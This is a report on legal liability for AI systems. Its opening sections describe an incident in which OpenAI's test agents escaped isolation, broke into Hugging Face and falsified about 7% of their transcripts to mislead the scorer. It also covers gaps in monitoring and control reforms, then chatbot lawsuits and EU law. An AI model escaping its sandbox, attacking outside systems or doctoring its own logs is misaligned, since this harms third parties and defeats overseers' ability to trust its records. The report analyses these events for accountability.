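This reason for removing safeguards applies only to some of them. A filter that refuses hacking requests would spoil a test of hacking ability, but having someone watch the agents or adding a second barrier around the test environment would not.

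### What OpenAI recorded and what it watched

OpenAI kept enough records to reconstruct most of the attack. It gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the message board. But the agents were trying to falsify these records, because they expected the scorer to read them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. The changes they found were small, but they show why an agent should not be able to alter its own logs.

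Few people were watching while the agents worked. OpenAI had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Its security tools, which monitored network and account activity for suspicious behavior, raised the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. OpenAI reports no alert during the attack.

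OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI has since improved its monitors using the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, so the older ones might have done worse. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a hacking test and found the message board, but the test continued.

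### Why Hugging Face disclosed the attack first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an alarm on the attacked systems that uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from routine activity. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

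Hugging Face could see that an AI system was responsible but not whose it was, and OpenAI did not know that it had information that would help answer that question. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board in May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp what the board meant. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's system only when they compared evidence and found that they were both looking at the same stolen credentials. An OpenAI server name had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.

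The agent identifiers that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would not have helped, because Hugging Face had no chance to ask for one. The company got an answer within four days of its disclosure because it had detected the attack and kept good records. A smaller company might not have detected the attack or kept good records.

### The Medicare and Irregular incidents

OpenAI took longer to learn of an earlier case. On 18 June, its agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI gave its warning nine days after the attack began. The difference suggests that the faster response in July owed more to Hugging Face's own detection than to any routine OpenAI had for checking where its agents had been.

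Responsibility is less clear when a second company helps run the tests. Meta had an incident in tests it ran with Irregular, a contractor that examines AI models for security risks, and blamed Irregular's misconfiguration. A misconfigured test environment can explain how an agent reached an outside system, but not why it attacked that system, which depends on how the developer trained the model. The developer also chooses the contractor and can check the environment before testing begins. It would therefore be fair to hold the contractor responsible for isolating the test environment and the developer responsible for the model's behaviour. The contract should specify who monitors the agents while they run.

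Responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in was divided among OpenAI's own staff, and the company could not blame a partner. One team saw the early signs, on-call staff decided that a test could continue, and other people restarted the tests after repairs. None of them seems to have both known the full situation and had a clear duty to stop the tests.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all use of the research model mainly responsible. It also paused one kind of training for the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its reports on 26 August, and it restarted that run two days later.

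Monitors must now read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that took part in the attack, whenever it uses tools in training or tests. For the more capable Astra models, this applies to all tool use. Staff receive the most serious alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This reverses the 27 June decision to keep the test running while people worked out what the alert meant.

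The first notification may itself take up to 30 minutes, so an attack could continue for an hour. In July the agents averaged more than 500 messages an hour. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for when nobody responds, which would make false alarms more disruptive but would remove the slowest part of the procedure. It is also writing down who may stop a run and who must approve a restart, and rewarding models in training for stopping when a task is broken or impossible.

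In September OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before continuing a frontier training run, meaning one that produces the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for the July test might have included the claims that the agents could not reach the internet, that staff would notice quickly if they did, and that someone would then stop them. The events of late May had already disproved the first claim, and the events of 27 June had disproved the third. Under such a requirement, OpenAI would have had to repair the argument before continuing, instead of fixing the flaws it knew about and restarting two days later.

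But a safety case written in April might have passed, because OpenAI had tested the environment, believed that it worked, and did not know about its flaws. Safety cases help most when a company must reopen the argument in response to new evidence, and when someone outside the company can judge it.

OpenAI set limits on outside scrutiny of the July attack. It chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could study, had the right to remove non-public information from their report, and kept its own response out of their remit. The investigators took no payment. They say they stand by their conclusions, but also that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have access like that of the NTSB,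 which investigated the Tempe crash and does not need an invitation from the company involved.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. METR has counted 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

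### Whether an agent can commit a computer crime

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Its basic provision on stolen information applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The case would be simple if an employee had ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI says that nobody did, and no published evidence suggests otherwise.

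In August, a federal appeals court considered how the law applies to agents in a far less serious case. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon tried to block the assistant and then sued. A lower court barred Perplexity from letting users use the assistant on Amazon, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning in three steps.

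First, only the browser on the user's computer contacted Amazon. Perplexity's servers received pictures of the user's screen and sent back instructions. Second, the user was therefore the one who gained access, with the assistant's help. Third, the assistant could not have gained access in Perplexity's place, because the law covers access by a person and a tool is not a person, "[h]owever advanced it is". The court added that unclear criminal laws should be read in the defendant's favour, and that ruling for Amazon might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

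Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests that the ruling may give some protection to developers whose agents act on a user's instructions. It would help OpenAI less, because OpenAI was itself the user in July. If the law attributes access to whoever gives the agent its task, the access was OpenAI's. The agents also ran on OpenAI's own computers, not through a customer's browser.

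OpenAI still has a strong argument that it lacked intent, because it told the agents to attack a test program, not Hugging Face. Its earlier warnings suggest that it should have known an escape was possible, but ignoring a risk is recklessness or carelessness, not intent. And if a tool cannot gain access in the legal sense, it presumably cannot supply the missing intent either. This leaves a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, though only in criminal law and in private claims that depend on it. The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the meaning of access and left other claims open, including negligence.

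Hugging Face would not have to prove intent in a negligence claim. After 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents in these tests had taken over one of its own systems, which made further intrusions easier to foresee. On causation, OpenAI itself has estimated that monitoring would have raised an alarm in time. Neither point depends on understanding the models' internal computations. The hardest question would probably be what reasonable care meant in July 2026, when no other company had reported an attack of this kind.

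### Allegations and findings

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. LASST, a legal advocacy group, and the state of Florida have sued OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into OpenAI and other AI developers. A lawsuit or an inquiry is not a finding, and some claims about OpenAI's agents are much better established than others.

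| Claim | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it, and outside researchers have studied the agents' messages and transcripts. |
| OpenAI failed to act on early warnings | OpenAI largely admits it. |
| OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software registry, in May | Independent researchers allege it, and OpenAI says it is investigating. |
| Agents tried to hack the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Press reports describe the attempts. |
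| OpenAI is legally liable for the harm | That is for the courts to decide. |

Dickinson Wright summarise the RubyGems allegation and the reports about government agencies. The second row depends on the difference between "could" and "should". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the technical report shows that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In the report, OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its summary, published the same day, says they "should have". A claimant would prefer the summary's wording, because it comes close to admitting a lack of care.

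In its defence, OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended and resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It adds that the research model mainly responsible was never meant for release, and that the safeguards on its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. It has also pointed out in court that it held back a later model that did not meet its safety standards.

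Lack of intent is a good defense to a CFAA charge, but not to a negligence claim. The rarity of the events is a weaker defense, because agents had exceeded their limits in similar ways in May and June. The argument about safeguards also helps the other side, because OpenAI had protections that work and chose not to use all of them in its most dangerous tests. OpenAI showed more caution afterwards by holding back a later model, but the lawsuits will depend on what it knew and did before the break-in.

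### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill that Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October would close the gap over intent. According to MeriTalk, the CFAA would apply to a company that knowingly runs an agent if the agent recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either the company or the developer. Murphy says the heads of AI companies could go to prison.

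Both rules would have applied to OpenAI in July, had they been law. It could hardly have denied knowing that its models could hack, since it was measuring that ability. The dispute would have been over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The rule for operators is harder to apply, because recklessness is a state of mind and it is unclear how an agent could have one. An outline in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* makes more sense, because there the user is liable for deploying an agent recklessly. The choice of words in the final text will matter a great deal. (California already bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted by itself.)

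Hawley argues that an AI agent is a product, and that a company that makes one recklessly should pay for the damage. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion column on a conservative site, objects that the blame belongs to whoever commits the act. It compares the bill to making a carmaker pay because robbers used one of its cars to get away. The objection is fair when a criminal uses an agent to break in, and the column's example is a group of Chinese hackers. It does not fit the July attack, in which no criminal was using the agents. In such a case, the victim bears the loss unless the companies that build and run the agents pay for it.

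The column also warns that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. The strength of this objection depends on the penalty. Having to pay for damage costs a careful company little, but the threat of prison under a standard as vague as "reasonable safeguards" could make even such a company avoid useful work, including tests of what its models can do.

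That would be a bad result, because a company that does not test its models will know less about the danger. The words "had reason to know" limit this problem, since a developer could not escape liability merely by choosing not to look for dangers. Lawmakers could limit it further by protecting tests that meet agreed rules for isolation and monitoring. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a separate House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would set security standards for agents. Companies, and later the courts, could use such standards to judge what counts as reasonable.

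*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that agents now work too fast and produce too much for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI. He asked for more public information about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge backed by the White House because a company could stop feeling bound by it. The Hawley–Murphy bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright described it on 9 November. RedState's columnist, who opposes the bill, expects no action before the next Congress.

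## Chatbots and hiring software in court

Courts have barely begun to deal with break-ins by AI agents, but people have been suing over chatbots and hiring software since at least 2023. Of the four disputes here, only a small claim over an air fare ended with a decision on who was liable. Another was settled, and the main questions in the other two are still open.

Final judgments, early rulings and settlements carry different weight. A final judgment decides what happened and who must pay. Early in an American lawsuit, a judge may rule only that a claim can proceed, which means that the law would provide a remedy if the claimant's allegations were true. A settlement ends the case without a court deciding what happened or who must pay.

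### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and spent months trying to get a refund.

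An Air Canada employee admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline still fought the claim before British Columbia's small claims tribunal. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page and relied on the terms of its contract with passengers.

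In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it gave misleading information because it didn't take reasonable care, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling Moffatt a service. Rivers understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and customers had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another. Air Canada's contract defence failed because the airline never produced the contract.

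Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, or C$812.02 in total. (The damages seem to be C$20 too low. Rivers made two C$10 slips in adding up the fares, and his own figures for fares and taxes give C$670.88.)

This was a final decision on liability, but it came from a small claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care is the least developed part of the decision. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers could not consider its testing or error rate.

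Suppose another airline tests its chatbot on 3,000 real questions and finds no errors. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the chatbot then misleads a customer, the airline can argue that it wasn't negligent because it took reasonable care. Rivers's reasoning about the website suggests that the airline should still pay, as it probably would for a wrong price on an ordinary page. However, he did not need to address this harder case, and courts don't have to follow his decision.

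### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app that lets people talk to chatbots playing characters, from celebrities to therapists. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, started using it in April 2023 and became strongly attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, in federal court in Florida.

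The defendants mainly argued that the chatbots' output was speech, which users had a constitutional right to receive, and that strict product liability, which applies only to products, did not cover the app because it was a service. On 21 May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of their motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The court accepted Garcia's allegations as true when deciding the motions, as the rules require.

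The court was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech. The companies had compared the chatbots to video games and social media, which have constitutional protection, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything. They could have raised the argument again later in the case.

In deciding whether the app was a product, the court separated its design from its content. American courts do not usually treat words or ideas as products, and parents have lost product liability claims over violent video games for that reason. Some of Garcia's complaints concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent material, and its characters imitated human habits such as hesitating and pausing to type. The court held that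 the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from such design defects. A Florida trial court had reasoned similarly about Lyft's ride-hailing app, which had allegedly distracted a driver before a crash.

People can see that an app lacks an age check without understanding its neural network. It is less clear whether a chatbot's human mannerisms are part of its design or its content, because many of them exist only in its words. In its order, the court treated them as design, at least for deciding whether the case could continue.

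#### Google as a supplier

Google did not make the app, but Garcia alleged that Character Technologies had built its model on technology that Google contributed. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration caused the defect. The court found her allegations sufficient, partly because Google had also supplied computing services suited to the start-up's needs. They would not have been sufficient if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to something Google had published.

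The same rule could apply to the developer of a general-purpose model used as a component in other companies' products. A developer that sells every customer the same model, and helps none of them build with it, has a good defense against the claim about integration, but that defense doesn't apply if the model itself is defective.

#### How the case ended

The ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove her allegations. It also made fighting on more burdensome for the defendants, because claimants can demand internal records once a case proceeds. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that defendants who eventually win may first have to disclose their design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories of this kind might give claimants false hope.

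A trial might have tested that prediction, but the parties settled. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that the agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes an agreement "in principle" that covered several families' lawsuits. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. Other courts may find the May 2025 order persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

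### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. According to their lawsuit, he had begun using ChatGPT in September 2024 to help with his studies. The law firm Anderson Kill summarises their allegations: ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods. They say OpenAI's design made this foreseeable, and that the lack of effective safeguards was a design defect.

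Their product liability claim relies partly on what consumers expect. *Benavides v. Tesla* raised the same question about a car, but people have much more experience with cars than with chatbots. Parents may expect a homework assistant never to explain methods of suicide. It is harder to say what an ordinary consumer expects the assistant to do when a user has been expressing despair for weeks.

The parents also have to show that ChatGPT is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have typically treated software as a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the product liability claims could fail, though the negligence claims would not depend on the answer. (The EU has settled the question in its own law, which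 will treat software as a product from December 2026.)

#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in November 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the company's argument that, if the death had a cause, it may have been "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI's terms require users to follow its usage policies, which, according to the filing quoted by PC Gamer, prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

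OpenAI also argues that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. It says the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reports.

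#### Misuse without a narrow purpose

Misuse is a stronger defence when the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is fairly easy to identify when a product has a narrow label. A clinic that used IDx-DR on a child would be outside the label, and its staff could know that from one sentence. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for study, work and conversation on almost any subject, so a teenager who moves from discussing homework to discussing his own distress has not clearly misused it.

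The ban in OpenAI's usage policies is evidence that OpenAI foresaw this kind of use, since a company that forbids something has evidently thought of it. The ban could still matter in deciding how much of the blame belongs to the user. But it does little to prevent the harm, because a contract is unlikely to deter a person in a suicidal crisis.

But if a developer had to pay for every misuse it could imagine, it could hardly offer a general-purpose model. A fairer test would be based on how common and serious the misuse is, whether the developer can detect it, and how much it would cost to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email is difficult to detect because the harmful link may never pass through the model. In *Raine*, the warning signs were in the conversation itself. The 100 referrals suggest that the software often responded to them, which supports OpenAI's claim that it had safeguards.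 But if it did respond, it is unclear why the conversations could continue as the parents describe.

The answer depends partly on what else the software could have done. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in serious danger in a given week, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about one alert in twelve would be right. That is good enough for showing a helpline number or refusing to discuss methods, which does little harm to a wrongly flagged user, but it is a poor basis for calling the police. Alerting a parent falls somewhere in between. After the lawsuit, OpenAI announced parental controls, including alerts when a teenager may be in distress. This suggests that such measures were feasible, but it doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI was careless to lack them earlier.

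Causation may be even harder to prove. Experts could rerun the conversations with stronger safeguards and compare ChatGPT's answers, but that would not show whether Raine would have lived. A jury would have to decide that from evidence about him, including the suicidal thoughts that OpenAI says he had before he used ChatGPT.

#### From one lawsuit to 33

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding. In November 2025, lawyers asked a court to coordinate the California cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises their motion. Five of the eight cases it discussed were for wrongful death, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48. In February 2026, a court coordinated twelve cases so that one judge could handle their common questions. In early 2026, Mondaq noted that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

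By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits, and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Lebanese family is suing OpenAI over the April 2026 death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

A recent social media case may help the families. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube over harm to a minor. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge distinguished harm caused by a platform's design from harm caused by its content. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but the judge did not think it protects them from liability for their own design. Meta says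 it expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

The distinction is harder to apply to chatbots. A social media company can change how its app recommends videos without changing the videos themselves, but OpenAI cannot make ChatGPT less inclined to agree with users without changing what it writes. The families can argue that this inclination is a design choice, since it comes from training and affects millions of conversations. OpenAI can answer that their complaint is about particular words. But OpenAI would find it hard to claim that somebody else wrote those words, as Meta can with its users' posts.

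State governments can avoid part of this problem by suing for consumer deception, a claim they can bring whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general filed separate suits in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. For a deception claim, a state needs to compare OpenAI's promises with ChatGPT's behaviour, and behavioural tests can supply much of the evidence.

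### Mobley v. Workday

In the chatbot cases, the person harmed was using the system, whereas job applicants often do not know that software is assessing them. Workday sells software that many employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California.

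Mobley argues that Workday's screening tools disproportionately reject applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. Under American law this is a claim of disparate impact, which does not require proof that anyone intended the disparity. Using a tool that gives unexplained scores can therefore be unlawful because of the pattern of its results. The employer or vendor can still defend the tool, for example by showing that it measures something the job requires.

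Workday's main defence was that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. The discrimination laws apply to employers, but they define an employer to include its agents. An agent here means a person or company to which an employer has delegated one of its functions, not an AI agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could proceed on this theory because he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role to Workday, whose tools recommended some candidates and rejected others. She distinguished this from software that simply applies an employer's criteria. For example, a spreadsheet that removes everyone without a nursing licence would not make its developer an agent of a hospital that used it.

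Lin rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, and she dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Workday had told the court that its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 Lin extended the group to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought.

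These rulings let claims proceed, but none establishes that the software discriminates. Workday can ask the court to break up the group after the two sides exchange evidence. It could argue, for instance, that employers configured the tools so differently that their applicants do not have a common complaint.

The agency theory makes practical sense because few employers have enough comparable applicants to test a tool for discrimination, while a vendor can pool data from many customers. But a tool that is unfair at one of 50 employers and fair at the rest may look acceptable in the pooled data.

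The theory still leaves employers subject to the same laws, and an employer that follows a vendor's ranking without checking it is still making hiring decisions. If Mobley wins, the vendor and the employer could both be liable for the same rejection, and they would then have to argue over how to divide the liability.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

In California, Air Canada could no longer make its argument about its chatbot. Since 1 January 2026, a state law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously.

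The law does not make these companies automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove the case, and most of the usual defences remain.

| Defendant's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The AI acted on its own, so nobody is responsible | Barred |
| The harm would have happened without the AI | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| A careful company could not have foreseen the harm | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
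| The user or another company was at fault | Allowed, as evidence about how to divide the fault |
| The claimant accepted the risk | Allowed, as one of the other defences the law leaves in place |

AB 316 therefore does not rule out OpenAI's main arguments in *Raine*, because OpenAI blames misuse, earlier suicidal thoughts and a breach of its terms, rather than claiming that ChatGPT acted autonomously. Raine died before the law took effect, and California statutes do not normally apply to earlier events, so a court may have to decide whether AB 316 affects his parents' case at all. The Habib family's case does not raise this problem, because Mathias Habib died in April 2026.

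The line between the first and third rows of the table will be hard to draw. A developer cannot argue that its model acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the model did. With an opaque system, these can be almost the same argument. Courts could distinguish them by asking whether the developer could have foreseen the type of harm, as IMDA's group considered for Alice's assistant. A developer may be unable to predict a particular sentence and still know that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice. If courts require that the developer foresaw the exact output, AB 316 will achieve very little.

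AB 316 has no direct effect on *Mobley*, which rests on federal discrimination law. AB 316 would matter more in a claim under California law by someone whose data an agent deleted or stole. It would prevent the agent's owner from blaming the agent, though not from blaming the model's developer.

### Five layers of human choice

AB 316 excludes the AI as the responsible party but provides no way to choose among the people and companies that remain. A proposal by Hilbert, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2026, traces responsibility through five layers of human choice: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and the care taken after release. A court can ask who made each choice without understanding the system's inner workings. The table applies these layers to the four disputes, relying largely on the claimants' allegations for the three American cases.

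| Layer | Moffatt | Garcia | Raine | Mobley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Air Canada wanted automated answers for customers | Character Technologies wanted characters that seem human | OpenAI allegedly put engagement ahead of safety | Workday built tools to rank and screen applicants |
| Training | Unknown | Character Technologies, allegedly with Google's technology | OpenAI | Workday |
| Deployment | Air Canada put the chatbot on its website | Character Technologies released the app without confirming ages | OpenAI offered ChatGPT for general use | Employers let the tools influence hiring |
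| User instruction | Moffatt asked an ordinary question | Setzer took part in role play | Raine asked about suicide, which OpenAI calls misuse | Employers chose the criteria for each job |
| Care after release | Air Canada noted the error only after a complaint | Character Technologies gave users no way to report problems | OpenAI had crisis referrals, which the parents call inadequate | Workday and employers could both test the results for bias |

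*Moffatt* is the easiest case. Air Canada controlled the chatbot's deployment and later care, and Moffatt did nothing wrong, so the tribunal could decide between them without knowing who trained the chatbot. If another company supplied it, that company would be a possible contributor under the layers, but its contract with Air Canada would probably determine whether it had to pay anything.

In *Garcia*, the training layer may involve two companies. Google would deserve more blame if its model already had the harmful tendency when Character Technologies received it, and less if the tendency came from later training or from the way the app presented its characters. Experts could compare how the original model and the finished app behave, if both still existed. Because the case settled, no court will make that comparison.

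*Raine* has the opposite problem. OpenAI made the choices at four of the five layers, but that does not automatically give it more of the fault, because the layers are not equally important and one very careless choice can matter more than four sensible ones. The layers also do not determine how much weight to give the instructions of a 16-year-old in distress. The *Benavides* jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to an adult driver who knew he was supposed to watch the road, which offers little guidance on how a jury should judge a child whom a chatbot may have influenced.

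The list of layers is also more useful for identifying a choice than for judging it. OpenAI chose to refer Raine to crisis services and to let the conversations continue. Whether that was careless depends on what other companies did, what OpenAI knew at the time, and how well the alternatives would have worked, none of which the list can show. Negligence law already covers these questions.

*Mobley* is difficult because choices at different layers interact. If older applicants do worse with Workday's tools, the cause could be Workday's training data, an employer's preference for recent graduates, or a combination in which the way the model scores work histories greatly strengthens a mild preference that would have done little harm by itself. An expert could run the same applications through the tools with and without each employer's criteria. A gap that remained without the criteria would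 point to Workday, and one that disappeared would point to the employer. If the gap appeared only when the model's scoring and the employer's criteria were combined, either party could have prevented it, and the test would give no reason to assign more responsibility to one than to the other.

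## EU product liability for software from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, whether people install it, use it online or subscribe to it. A company that makes a defective AI system is therefore strictly liable to the people the system injures. American courts are still deciding, case by case, whether an app or a chatbot is a product.

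The Directive covers products that companies first supply or put to use in the EU from 9 December 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", which left products from that day under neither the new directive nor the 1985 one. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and DLA Piper expects the two regimes to run side by side for about ten years (*Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Older software can still come under the new rules, because EU law treats a substantially modified product as a new product. For example, a health app launched in 2025 would come under them if an update in 2027 made it recommend doses of medicine, or if learning from its users changed it as much.

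### What the injured person has to prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The Directive covers only damage suffered by people, so a company cannot claim for its own losses. It would also exclude many of the losses in earlier cases.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including psychological harm that doctors recognise | Yes |
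| Family photos that an app deletes | Yes, though there may be nothing to pay if the owner has a free backup |
| PocketOS's reservation data | No, because the data were for business use |
| Moffatt's extra air fare | No, because the loss was purely financial |
| A job lost through a discriminatory ranking | No, but discrimination law may apply |
| Private documents leaked in a break-in | No, but data protection law may apply |

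The directive covers damage to property that its owner uses partly for work, such as a laptop, but it covers destroyed or corrupted data only if the owner does not use the data for work at all.

The Directive removes the €500 threshold for property damage and allows no upper limit on compensation. A contract cannot exclude or cap this liability towards an injured person. The caps in AI developers' consumer terms would therefore not protect the developers if a defective model injured someone in the EU, but the caps could still matter if the model only lost someone money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes the client bear losses from its AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money.

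### When software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how people can be expected to use the product. This covers misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the way children behave. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under this test, neither Tesla's manual nor the ban on self-harm in OpenAI's usage policies would have been a complete defence.

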